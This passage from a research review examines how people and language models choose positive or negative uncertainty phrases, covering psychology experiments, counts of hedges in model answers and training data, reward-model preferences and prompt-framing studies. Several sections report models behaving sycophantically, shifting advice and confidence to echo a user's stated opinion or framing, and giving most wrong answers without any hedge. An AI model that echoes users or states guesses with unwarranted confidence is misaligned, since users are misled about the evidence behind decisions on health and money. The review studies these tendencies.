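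The researchers tested this on 60 students' recommendations of a migraine treatment. For the 45 students whose answers the model fitted well enough to analyse, it explained the responses best if they were comparing positive phrases with low probabilities and negative phrases with higher ones. The researchers inferred these comparisons from the recommendations themselves, so the good fit is only indirect evidence of what the students had in mind.

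A later experiment changed people's expectations directly. Honda, Matsuka and Ueda (2020), in *The effect of context on decisions*, asked Japanese adults whether a friend should have an operation at a particular hospital, after another friend had described the operation's chance of success in words. One group read about appendicitis and thought operations for it generally succeeded 89% of the time. The other read about a serious disease and put the success rate at 36%. Both groups translated the phrases into similar probabilities, but they gave different recommendations.

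| | Appendicitis | Serious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Probability heard in positive phrases | 40.7% | 38.2% |
| Recommendation after positive phrases (0–100) | 30.9 | 46.2 |
| Probability heard in negative phrases | 25.6% | 24.7% |
| Recommendation after negative phrases (0–100) | 15.8 | 29.2 |

A 40% success rate is terrible for an appendix operation and fairly good for the serious disease, so the comparison is relevant to choosing a hospital. But people may also be more willing to recommend a risky operation when the disease is serious, whatever success rate they expect. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

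### The simulations by Honda and colleagues

If direction reveals what the speaker expected, it could help a listener make a decision by indicating whether the chance is currently high or low. A listener who hears words doesn't know the exact probability, and the speaker may not know it either. If the listener knew the chance was 30%, it wouldn't matter to the decision whether the speaker had expected 10% or 90%.

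Honda (2023), in *Cognitive science study on rational decision making from the perspective of communication*, reports computer simulations of this situation. They work as follows:

1. A decision maker chooses between a gamble and an option without risk.
2. The gamble's chance of paying out changes over time.
3. Neither the decision maker nor the speaker knows the current chance.
4. The speaker estimates it and describes it with a probability phrase.
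5. The decision maker chooses an option, given the phrase and the two possible gains.

The simulations also include errors in the speaker's estimates, the speaker's preference for positive or negative phrases, and differences in how decision makers interpret the phrases and value money. A choice counts as rational if it has the higher expected value, which is the gain multiplied by its true probability.

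Honda compared four types of decision maker. One ignored direction, and two followed it, either moderately or strongly, by taking more risks after positive phrases and fewer after negative ones. The fourth did the reverse. Those who followed direction made more rational choices than those who ignored it, and those who reversed it did worst. Ignoring direction gave particularly poor results when the gamble had a medium chance of paying out.

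In *The rational side of decision “bias” based on verbal probabilities*, Gu, Honda and colleagues likewise found that following a phrase's direction helped listeners, even though speakers were biased and the phrases were vague.

A simpler example shows why this can work. Suppose the safe option gives 50 points and the gamble gives 100 points or nothing. Half the time, the chance of winning the gamble has risen to 60%, and the speaker says a win is "possible". The other half, it has fallen to 40%, and the speaker says a win is "uncertain". The table gives the listener's expected points.

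| Listener's rule | After "possible" | After "uncertain" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow direction | 60 (gamble) | 50 (safe) | 55 |
| Always take the safe option | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always gamble | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Reverse direction | 50 (safe) | 40 (gamble) | 45 |

The listener gains from following a phrase's direction because the speaker's choice of phrase depends on how likely the event is. If the speaker tossed a coin to choose between "possible" and "uncertain", every rule in the table would average 50.

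The simulations can therefore show only that following direction helps when speakers choose phrases by a rule and listeners respond in line with that rule, not that people are right to follow direction in general. Honda states the same condition. The evidence that human speakers have such a rule comes from the experiments on changed expectations. A salesman who calls every investment "promising" breaks the rule, and a customer who keeps following his phrases may lose money.

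### Tact and the severity of an outcome

Listeners can also misjudge why a speaker hedged. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert found that people took "possible" in a medical diagnosis to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Their explanation is that the more severe the condition, the more likely a listener is to think that the doctor is being tactful, and therefore is surer than the word suggests.

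This correction is sometimes right. Teigen gives the example of doctors who call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and keep "probably" for when they are quite certain. Patients often recognise such understatements. But if the doctor is unsure, a patient who allows for tact will be more frightened than the evidence warrants. *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* cites evidence that people can interpret even percentages as a way to soften bad news, so using numbers instead may not prevent the misunderstanding.

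Research on this kind of tact has concentrated on listeners, as *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* notes, so it provides less evidence of how often speakers soften bad news. The severity effect is also separate from direction. "Possible" points to the illness being present for both deafness and insomnia, and only the probability people infer from it changes.

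### Whether a language model's choice carries information

The argument that listeners are right to follow direction applies to a language model only if the model's choice between "possible" and "uncertain" depends on something relevant to the user's decision. The model wouldn't need human motives for this, just as a thermometer doesn't need them to give informative readings.

Models plausibly learn this human pattern from their training text. They learn to predict which words come next, and people tend to write "not certain" after a high estimate has fallen and "probable" after a low one has risen. A model that has learned this pattern should reproduce it when a conversation includes an earlier estimate. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that although models attach different numbers to probability words than people do, they largely share the human ordering, which suggests that they learn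 a good deal about these phrases from people.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* found a moderate correlation between how often uncertainty phrases occur in collections of text and how often six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, used them in answers. The researchers couldn't confirm that the models had trained on those texts. The correlation also concerns only overall frequency, so a model could copy people's general preference for "possible" without learning when they switch to "uncertain". In that case, users couldn't infer from the model's choice of word what they could infer from a person's.

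*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* also contains much of the case against inheritance. People hedge partly to protect relationships and reputations, whereas developers train models to produce answers that users like. The paper argues that this training can favour confident wording because it seems more helpful. It also found that models hedged differently depending on the role they were playing, even when the questions stayed the same. Individual people tend to use uncertainty phrases fairly consistently, but models apparently do not. A user can learn what a cautious friend means by "possible", but this is harder with a model whose usage shifts between conversations.

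Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, could reverse the human pattern. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites a study in which the user's uncertainty influenced the model's. Suppose a user believes that a treatment has a 90% chance of working, but the evidence supports 60%. A human adviser correcting this belief would tend to say that success is "not certain". A sycophantic model might call it "quite possible", which the user could take to mean that the prospects were better than expected. In the points example, a speaker with this habit would say "possible" after the chance had fallen and "uncertain" after it had risen. A listener who followed direction would then average 45 points, less than one who ignored it.

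If a model had a constant positive bias and always said "possible", a user who followed the direction of its phrases would always gamble. In the original example, this would still average 50 points, the same as always taking the safe option. But if the chance fell to 20% instead of 40%, gambling every time would average only 40.

Users may also see tact where there is none. Someone told by a chatbot that cancer is "possible" might assume that the chatbot is breaking bad news gently, when it would have used the same word about a cold. Users can't see why a model chose a phrase, so they have little basis for deciding whether to correct for tact.

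Researchers could repeat the profiler experiment with a language model to test whether it chooses direction as people do. They would ask it to describe a 60% probability in words, once after an earlier estimate of 30% and once after 90%. Positive phrases after 30% and negative phrases after 90% would be evidence that the model's direction carries the same information as a person's. Positive phrases in both cases would fit a default or a directional bias. Negative phrases after 30% and positive phrases after 90% would fit sycophancy.

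## Counts of uncertainty phrases in model answers and training data

The most direct way to measure directional bias in models' hedges would be to count the positive and negative phrases in many answers, but nobody seems to have published such a count. Researchers have counted how often models hedge and how often they sound certain or uncertain, which gives some indirect evidence about direction.

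Models answer most factual questions without hedging. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, ChatGPT never declined to answer and was wrong 67% of the time, but it used phrases such as "it appears" or "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses.

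A newer count, *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models were asked 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. The prompt didn't mention confidence, so any hedges were the models' own. The table gives the share of answers that contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

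| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete questions | 8.2% | 22.3% |
| Incomplete questions | 16.4% | 27.3% |
| Both | 11.1% | 24.7% |

These figures amount to about 17% of all answers, or 14% of answers to the complete questions. The models hedged more when they were wrong, but three quarters of their wrong answers still had no hedge. That share ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Sadi and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, and there seems to be no comparable count for the leading closed models of late 2026.

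Sadi and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues (2026) to explain why models guess. If developers score models only on correct answers, "I don't know" earns nothing, whereas a guess sometimes earns a point. This explains why models rarely decline to answer, but it doesn't fully explain the missing hedges. A model could hedge its guesses without lowering its score, because "It's probably Paris" would earn the same point as "It's Paris".

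Models that leave out hedges in short answers, such as the name of a capital city, may still use many in longer texts such as essays. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes hesitancy that reflects real limits of knowledge from hesitancy that is only performed. Its measure of the density of performed hesitancy averaged 0.114 in texts by language models, compared with 0.057 in texts by human experts and 0.058 in texts by non-experts. The study defines its markers differently from the counts of short answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

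### A count of nine models from 2023

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) made a much larger count in *Relying on the Unreliable*, although the models are now old. Between June and November 2023, they put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models. They combined each question with 49 prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries across the nine models.

The researchers found the uncertainty phrases by reading answers, writing search patterns for the phrases they saw, and checking random samples by hand. They repeated this six times, until the patterns were over 90% accurate. The final list had 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners.

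When the prompt contained only the question, 5% of answers included a phrase about certainty. The share rose to 16% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 65% when it asked the model to express its certainty. Across the 48 prompts other than the plain question, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Forty of these prompts explicitly asked for expressions of certainty or uncertainty, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer of both.

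Answers with strengtheners were correct 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models' wording was therefore somewhat informative about accuracy, but nearly half of the answers with strengtheners were wrong. Six of the nine models clearly used more strengtheners than weakeners, Claude 2 was more balanced, and two smaller models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, used more weakeners.

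### Hedges in training text

A language model first learns from a large collection of text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Each stage could affect how it hedges.

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) studied the first stage by searching for uncertainty phrases in the Stack Exchange text of the Pile, a public collection of training text. Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer websites. The table shows uses per million words.

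| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People who answered questions sounded less certain than people who asked them. Politeness may be part of the reason. In a sample of posts, people who asked questions often wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who answered often used "I think" to soften an instruction or correction.

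All four phrases in the table are positive, so the table shows a difference in strength, not direction. The same researchers also examined 100 uses of "100%", half from questions and half from answers. Only three expressed complete certainty. Twenty-two expressed uncertainty with a negation, as in "I'm not 100% sure" (14 from questions and 8 from answers).

On these websites, "it could be" and "maybe it's" were more typical of answers, while "not 100% sure" was, if anything, more typical of questions. A model that learned to answer questions from such pages might pick up positive hedges more than negative ones. This is a guess based on two positive phrases and 22 uses of one negative phrase, and a proper test would need many more phrases.

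*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* extends the search to news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and books. The mix of uncertainty phrases varied considerably between these kinds of text, so how a model hedges probably depends on its training data and on which kind of text a user's question resembles.

The paper also counts phrases in four collections of example instructions and answers that developers use in the next stage of training. It sorts the phrases into strengtheners, weakeners and a neutral or ambiguous group. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. However, neutral or ambiguous phrases were the majority in every collection except Aya.

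The list of strengtheners is also very broad. It includes "will", "should", "fact" and "evidence", which often have nothing to do with how sure a writer is. For example, "you should preheat the oven" could add to the count. The result is therefore only weak evidence that this stage teaches models to sound certain.

### Hedges in human feedback

The evidence is stronger about the last stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this stage, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

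Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from before and after training on human feedback. The earlier versions used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the later versions used more strengtheners. One GPT-3 model that had learned to follow instructions from examples, but had not been trained on human feedback, still used more weakeners. This suggests that the reversal came from the feedback training.

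The researchers then tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They gave it questions about capital cities, with responses that used 30 common phrasings. A higher score means the model predicts that people will like the response more.

| Wording | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 0.82 |
| Weakener | −1.86 |

These scores fit how the nine models behaved. Plain statements score best, and the models rarely add an uncertainty phrase unless asked. Strengtheners lower the score less than weakeners do, and most of the models preferred strengtheners when a prompt asked for an uncertainty phrase. However, OpenAssistant's reward model wasn't used to train the GPT, LLaMA-2 or Claude models, so the scores only illustrate how such training could produce this behaviour.

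The penalty for weakeners may come from human choices in the training data. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets of paired answers used to train the reward model. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly less common in preferred texts (2.72% versus 2.95%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

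The researchers conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not particularly in favor of certainty. The differences are small, and the comparison doesn't separate wording from quality, so if weaker answers contain more hedges, annotators could have rejected them for their content. This objection applies less to the reward-model test, which used the same kind of simple question throughout.

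*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that Leng and colleagues (2025) also found a preference for certainty in a reward model and in a language model trained with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from people's choices without a separate reward model. They studied confidence scores from 1 to 10 instead of words, so their work supports the idea that training on preferences favours confidence but has little bearing on the direction of bias in uncertainty phrases.

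Similar pressure could come from AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. If a judge marks down hedged answers, developers who train or select models by its grades will end up with models that hedge less. Lee and colleagues investigated this risk in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* told its AI judge to ignore expressions of confidence when checking whether an answer was correct.

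Training on preferences could also create a directional bias. If a reward model scores "I'm not certain it's Paris" lower than "It's possibly Paris", training would push the language model towards the positive phrase, even if its internal confidence stayed the same. The average for weakeners combines phrases of both directions, so it can't show whether this happens.

### Why these counts do not measure direction

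The same problem affects all the counts, because strengtheners and weakeners each include phrases of both directions. The table sorts some phrases from the word lists in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* by the direction that the psychology tests would give them.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed as strengtheners** | Likely, almost certain, definitely | Impossible |
| **Listed as weakeners** | Possible, perhaps, maybe | Doubtful, unlikely, not certain |

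A model could replace every "possible" with "doubtful" and its number of weakeners would stay the same.

Researchers also disagree about which phrases count as hedges, and this affects positive phrases most. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* lists "likely" and "I believe" as strengtheners, but Zhou and colleagues treated "I believe" as a weakener in 2023. Sadi and colleagues put "likely" in the same group as plain statements, so an answer such as "It's likely Paris" wouldn't count as hedged. A study that leaves out mild positive hedges but includes "not certain" will make a model's hedging look more negative than it is.

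Other studies combine the phrases into a single score. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models to judge personal conflicts that people had described on Reddit. They measured how confident the explanations sounded by counting words such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtracting the number of words such as "perhaps" and "possibly", and dividing by the length of the text. This works as a measure of tentativeness, but the score stays the same when one uncertainty word on the list replaces another, even if the two words differ in direction.

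Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, came closer to measuring direction, although that wasn't their aim. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated risk estimates for events such as floods or cancer. The models had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was, each from a list of seven.

The list of likelihood phrases ran from "virtually certain" to "exceptionally unlikely". All the phrases for high probabilities were positive and all those for low probabilities were negative, so the models' choices can't show a directional bias. A model that chose "unlikely" for a 25% risk might have used "a small chance" if the list had offered it.

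The list for certainty is more useful because its two middle phrases, "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", are close in strength but opposite in direction. All nine models relied on a few moderate phrases such as these, however precise the estimates were. A consistent preference for one of the two would hint at directional bias, but the paper discusses them together as examples of moderate wording. In one follow-up test, the researchers removed both phrases from the list because they were the closest in meaning. That makes sense for a scale of strength, but it removes the best comparison for direction.

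*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* separates positive from negative wording, but it tests how models interpret phrases that researchers give them. It doesn't count the phrases models use in their own answers.

Researchers could start with the answers that Sadi and colleagues have published from all their models. About 200 of these answers contain hedges, which could be sorted by direction without running a model again. Researchers would also need to restore phrases such as "likely" that the original coding left out, and to collect people's answers to the same questions for comparison.

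### An illustration with common phrases

Zhou and colleagues published lists of the phrases that models used most, along with the phrasings they later showed to users. The table applies the "because" test to some of these phrases, with "Paris" as the answer. It is only an illustration, because the reasons are based on what sounds natural, not on an experiment.

| Phrase | What fits after "because" | Direction |
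|---|---|---|
| It is possible it's Paris | A reason for Paris | Positive |
| It could be Paris | A reason for Paris | Positive |
| I think it's Paris | A reason for Paris | Positive |
| I'm fairly certain it's Paris | A reason for Paris | Positive |
| It seems unlikely that it's Paris | A reason against Paris | Negative |
| It is not clear that it's Paris | A reason against Paris, or missing information | Negative |
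| I'm not completely certain it's Paris | A reason against Paris, or a gap in the speaker's knowledge | Negative |
| I don't know | A gap in the speaker's knowledge | None |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's Paris | Depends on which half the reason explains | Mixed |

The answering-word test helps with the less obvious cases. "Yes, but I'm not completely certain" sounds natural and "No, but I'm not completely certain" sounds odd, so the phrase is negative. "I don't know" makes no claim about Paris, so neither test applies.

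"I'm not sure, maybe it's Paris" contains a negative phrase about the speaker's knowledge and a positive one about the answer. Because the positive phrase comes last, the listener is probably left thinking that Paris may be right. "Maybe it's Paris, but I'm not sure" contains the same two hedges but ends with the doubt. Searching for a single phrase would miss this difference, labeling both sentences negative if the phrase is "not sure" and positive if it is "maybe". A better count would record both hedges and their order.

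Sentences that mix negative and positive hedges may be fairly uncommon. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models asked to express uncertainty mostly used about one uncertainty phrase per sentence, even when they weren't told to limit themselves to one. Models could still put a negative hedge in one sentence and a positive one in the next.

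By the same tests, only two of the 20 most common weakeners in the count of 2023 models are positive: "it is possible" (1,847 uses) and "it could be" (737). Sixteen are negative, including "I'm not sure" (2,338) and "I cannot say for certain" (1,795). The other two, "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", are unclear. Negative phrases account for about 72% of the uses of these 20 weakeners, positive ones for 13% and unclear ones for 14%.

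The apparent strong negative lean may not reflect how models normally hedge. The list covers only weakeners. The researchers put phrases that fell between weakeners and strengtheners in a separate group, which probably contains many positive hedges, such as "I'm fairly certain". The 20 most common strengtheners, such as "I am confident", are all positive, and adding them to the 20 weakeners would make 63% of the uses positive. Strengtheners aren't hedges, but the change shows how much the result depends on which phrases researchers count.

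The prompts probably affected the models' wording too. Most asked about certainty, and some contained phrases such as "not 100% certain" or "unsure" that a model could copy. English speakers who use the word "certain" to express less than full certainty usually negate it. If the prompts had asked how likely each answer was, the models might have written "likely" or "possible" more often.

Some of the negative phrases may not have applied to the model's own answer. In a multiple-choice test, a model can write that option B "seems unlikely" while explaining why option C is correct, which indirectly supports its answer. Sadi and colleagues met a similar problem in 2026, when models used "I'm not sure" to ask what a question referred to. Two raters had marked many such replies as wrong answers, and the researchers had to correct 247 labels for clarification requests and refusals.

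When a prompt doesn't ask about certainty, the hedges that researchers quote from model answers are mostly positive. The news test gave "it appears" and "it's possible" as examples, and Sadi and colleagues gave "I think" and "might". Researchers chose these examples to explain what they were counting, so the examples may not be typical. They are consistent with models tending to use positive phrases in ordinary answers and negative ones when a prompt asks about certainty, but no count has tested this.

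## Prompt experiments on how a question's wording changes the model's hedges

The many negative phrases in the 2023 count by Zhou and colleagues could have come from the models' default wording or from prompts that asked about certainty. To find out which, researchers need to keep the facts fixed and change only the wording around them. Several groups have run such experiments, but they measured the models' advice, answers or confidence, or the strength of their hedges. None recorded whether freely worded hedges were positive or negative.

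### The same odds as success or failure

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, from October 2026, tests whether a model's advice depends on whether the user states the same odds as a chance of success or of failure. The researchers had GPT-5 draft 288 high-stakes decisions and kept 240 of them, 60 each from healthcare, finance, legal matters, and education and careers. They wrote four versions of each decision, with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome, and stated each chance in three ways, which made 2,880 prompts.

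In one scenario, someone is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. With a 60% chance of a good outcome, the three versions are:

| Version | How the prompt states the odds |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The estimated probability of a positive outcome is 60% |
| Success | A 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome |
| Failure | A 40% chance that it will not |

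Each prompt then asks, "What should I do?" The model has to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", rate the risk and its own confidence from 1 to 5, and explain its answer briefly. Suppose it answers the success version with "uncertain" and a risk of 3, and the failure version with "no" and a risk of 4. The researchers would count this as a change of advice and a one-point rise in rated risk, but not as a reversal, which requires a "yes" to one version and a "no" to the other. "Uncertain" is a defensible answer to both prompts, since neither gives the size of the possible gain or loss. But the odds are identical, so they don't justify answering the two prompts differently.

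The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. The advice differed between the success and failure versions in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons, or 32.4%.

| Change from the success version to the failure version | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| "Uncertain" to "no" | 1,301 |
| "Yes" to "uncertain" | 681 |
| "No" to "uncertain", or "uncertain" to "yes" | 129 |
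| Reversal between "yes" and "no" | 42 |

When the prompt mentioned failure, at least 92% of the changes went against taking the action. The share of comparisons with a change ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23% and GPT-5 at 33%.

Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, repeated answers to the same prompt disagreed 7% of the time, while answers to the success and failure versions disagreed 34% of the time. When the prompt gave both probabilities ("60% that it will, 40% that it will not"), disagreement between the two versions fell to about 7%. Telling the model to ignore the framing reduced it only to 23%.

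The failure version raised the risk rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. The two versions also contain different numbers, such as 20% and 80%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mentioning failure from the effect of the number's size.

The study measured advice and, to a lesser extent, strength. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which version had produced which answer. They rated answers to the failure version as making the action sound riskier and steering the user more firmly, but their ratings of certainty did not differ reliably between versions. The study did not measure direction. The label "uncertain" meant withholding advice, and the models had no positive alternative such as "possibly", so it doesn't count as a negative hedge.

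Following the frame may not always be a mistake. A real user who writes "a 40% chance that it will not" may be signalling doubts, and a human adviser might sensibly take them into account. Here the wording came from a template and carried no such signal, but a model cannot distinguish a template from a worried user.

### When the user suggests an answer

A user can also push a model more directly by stating an opinion. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) added remarks such as "It is probably not the case" to questions without a settled answer. They used 500 personal conflicts from Reddit, 500 pairs of answers to compare, and 500 debate questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. Each remark had a positive and a negative version, at low, medium or high certainty.

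Their score compares how often a model gives an answer when the user leans towards it and when the user leans away. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 0 means the user's remark makes no difference and 1 means the model gives the answer ten times as often when the user leans towards it.

Five of the six models followed the user on average in all three sets of questions. On the debate questions, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B averaged about 0.65, meaning they gave an answer more than four times as often when the user favoured it. On the Reddit conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times as often. The sixth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, followed the user on the other questions but tended to go against the user on the debate questions, especially when the user sounded certain.

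Some of the averages should be read with care because a few extreme scores can raise an average a lot. The highest single score, 5.97 for Mistral Large 3, is almost the maximum the formula allows. A model would get this score by choosing an answer about 93% of the time when the user favoured it and never when the user opposed it.

Bhalla and Gligorić had models reply with a single token, such as "yes" or "no", which left no room for a hedge. They found that a model's position often follows the user's, so its hedges might too.

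Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, studied the model's confidence as well as its answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites this study as evidence that a user's uncertainty influences the model's. The researchers suggested an answer to the model and sometimes added "I am about 20% sure I am correct" or the same sentence with 80%. The tasks were exam-style questions and forecasts of how conversations would end, such as whether a negotiation would lead to a deal.

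Wrong suggestions lowered the models' accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points on the exam-style questions and by 17 to 49 points on the forecasts. The user's stated confidence had much less effect. Accuracy fell at most 2.8 points more when the user claimed to be "80% sure" than when the user claimed to be "20% sure", and for one small model it fell slightly less. These models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B, are now old, and newer ones may respond more to a user's doubts.

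The researchers estimated the model's confidence from its own rating from 1 to 10 or from its token probabilities, and converted these into a probability that the answer was correct. They calculated the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. An estimate of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong. When users' own confidence was well calibrated, the estimates became slightly more accurate after "80% sure" and slightly less accurate after "20% sure".

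The study measured the quality of the models' confidence estimates, which can get worse when a model becomes either too confident or too doubtful. It therefore doesn't show that models copy their users' level of confidence. Because the estimates were numerical, it also has no bearing on the direction of bias in uncertainty phrases. It does suggest that users would have trouble noticing their influence on a model's answer, since only 1.5% of a sample of Qwen2's explanations mentioned that the answer depended on the user's suggestion.

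### Roles, commands and worrying subjects

The role experiment in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* kept the questions the same and varied the relationship between the speakers. The researchers put 250 trivia questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R+, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Medium. They used a neutral setting and eight roles, including an employee answering a boss, a student answering a teacher, a suspect answering an interrogator and a citizen answering a monarch. The prompt told the models to choose whether to express their confidence in words, as a percentage or not at all.

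In the neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words or as a percentage, or did neither. When playing citizens addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, and often used both forms despite the instruction to pick one. Similarly, people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher rank. But rank may not be the only cause, because the roles also came with goals, such as an employee impressing the boss or a suspect avoiding suspicion.

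To test whether the hedges were appropriate, the researchers used Yule's Y, which measures how well strengtheners go with correct answers and weakeners with wrong ones. It works as follows:

1. Multiply the number of correct answers with strengtheners by the number of wrong answers with weakeners, and take the square root.
2. Multiply the number of wrong answers with strengtheners by the number of correct answers with weakeners, and take the square root.
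3. Subtract the second result from the first, and divide by their sum.

A score of 1 is the best possible, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the model uses its hedges exactly the wrong way round. Suppose a model attaches strengtheners to 40 correct and 10 wrong answers, and weakeners to 10 correct and 10 wrong answers. The square roots are √(40 × 10) = 20 and √(10 × 10) = 10, so Y is (20 − 10)/(20 + 10), or 0.33.

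Scores varied by model and role, from 1, for perfect use, to negative values, where strengtheners accompanied wrong answers more often than weakeners did. The extremes may be less dramatic than they sound, because Y reaches 1 whenever either number in the second step is zero. A model that rarely uses weakeners can therefore get a perfect score from a handful of answers.

The models' hedging also varied between exam subjects when the researchers asked 100 questions on each without assigning roles, so some of the variation must come from something other than social relationships. Both experiments measured the form of the hedges and how well their strength matched accuracy. Neither the counts of weakeners nor Yule's Y measures the direction of bias.

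Users can change how strongly a model hedges by asking. In *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, a high-school student put 50 factual and 50 subjective questions to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version of each question invited caveats and nuance, one added nothing, and one demanded "a straight answer", with "No maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o-mini scored the hedging in each of the 900 answers from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

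| Question type | Invites caveats | Nothing added | Demands a straight answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Subjective | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

The post attributes this to commanding phrasing and says the prompts avoided explicit instructions against hedging, but "no maybes, no qualifiers" is such an instruction. The experiment therefore mainly shows that models follow it. A fairer test of tone would compare a polite and a commanding request for the same thing. The scoring was also rough. In a sample of 100 answers, a human rater gave exactly the same score for 67 and a score within one point for 92.

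A hedge can move to later in an answer instead of disappearing. For example, when asked whether eating meat is ethical, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" as instructed, then added that leaving out the qualifiers had been misleading. The score measures only the amount of hedging, so it can't show whether the models dropped more positive or negative phrases.

Chatbots seem to give worried users less precise answers about probability. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots, as a patient might, what words such as "rare" or "possible" meant for a medical risk. They varied the severity of the condition and whether the patient sounded anxious. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 failed to give a number about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Grok 2.0 and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

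A severe condition multiplied the odds that an answer had no number by about 3.3, and anxious wording multiplied them by about 4.6. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43% of answers to anxious patients had no number, which implies about 19% of answers to other patients. Anxious wording also made the answers 69% longer. When the researchers required a number, severity or anxiety significantly changed the number given for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word.

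Jackson and colleagues recorded whether the chatbots gave a number and which one, but not whether a chatbot that declined to translate "possible" into a percentage did so in positive or negative terms.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues had models choose phrases from a list for the same simulated estimates in six settings, including floods, cancer, restaurant recommendations and trips to see the northern lights. The setting affected how well most models' phrases matched the numbers, but had almost no effect on GPT-5.4. High stakes didn't consistently improve or worsen the match.

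All nine models overstated likelihood on average, although GPT-5.4 did so by only about one percentage point. The list had only positive phrases for high probabilities, so overstating likelihood favours positive phrases. The overstatement could reflect a positive lean in the models, or equally a difference between the numbers they and people attach to phrases. A model that takes "likely" to mean a lower probability than people do would make the same choices as one with a positive lean.

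### How to separate a fixed lean from an echo

A direct test would let models choose their own words for a probability near the middle of the scale, where phrases of either direction fit. For example, a user could write that a treatment helps about half of patients and ask the model to describe their own chances without numbers. One version of the prompt would add, "It's going to work for me," and the other, "It's going to fail." The table uses invented percentages to show what different tendencies might look like.

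| Tendency | Positive phrases when the user expects success | Positive phrases when the user expects failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed positive lean | 90% | 90% |
| Echo of the user | 90% | 10% |
| Lean and echo together | 90% | 60% |
| Correction of the user | 10% | 90% |

The gap between the two columns measures the echo, and their average measures the lean. In the third row, the gap is 30 points and the average is 75%. Whether 75% is a bias depends on how people reply to the same messages. Their replies would probably be closer to the last row, because people choose a phrase's direction to correct expectations.

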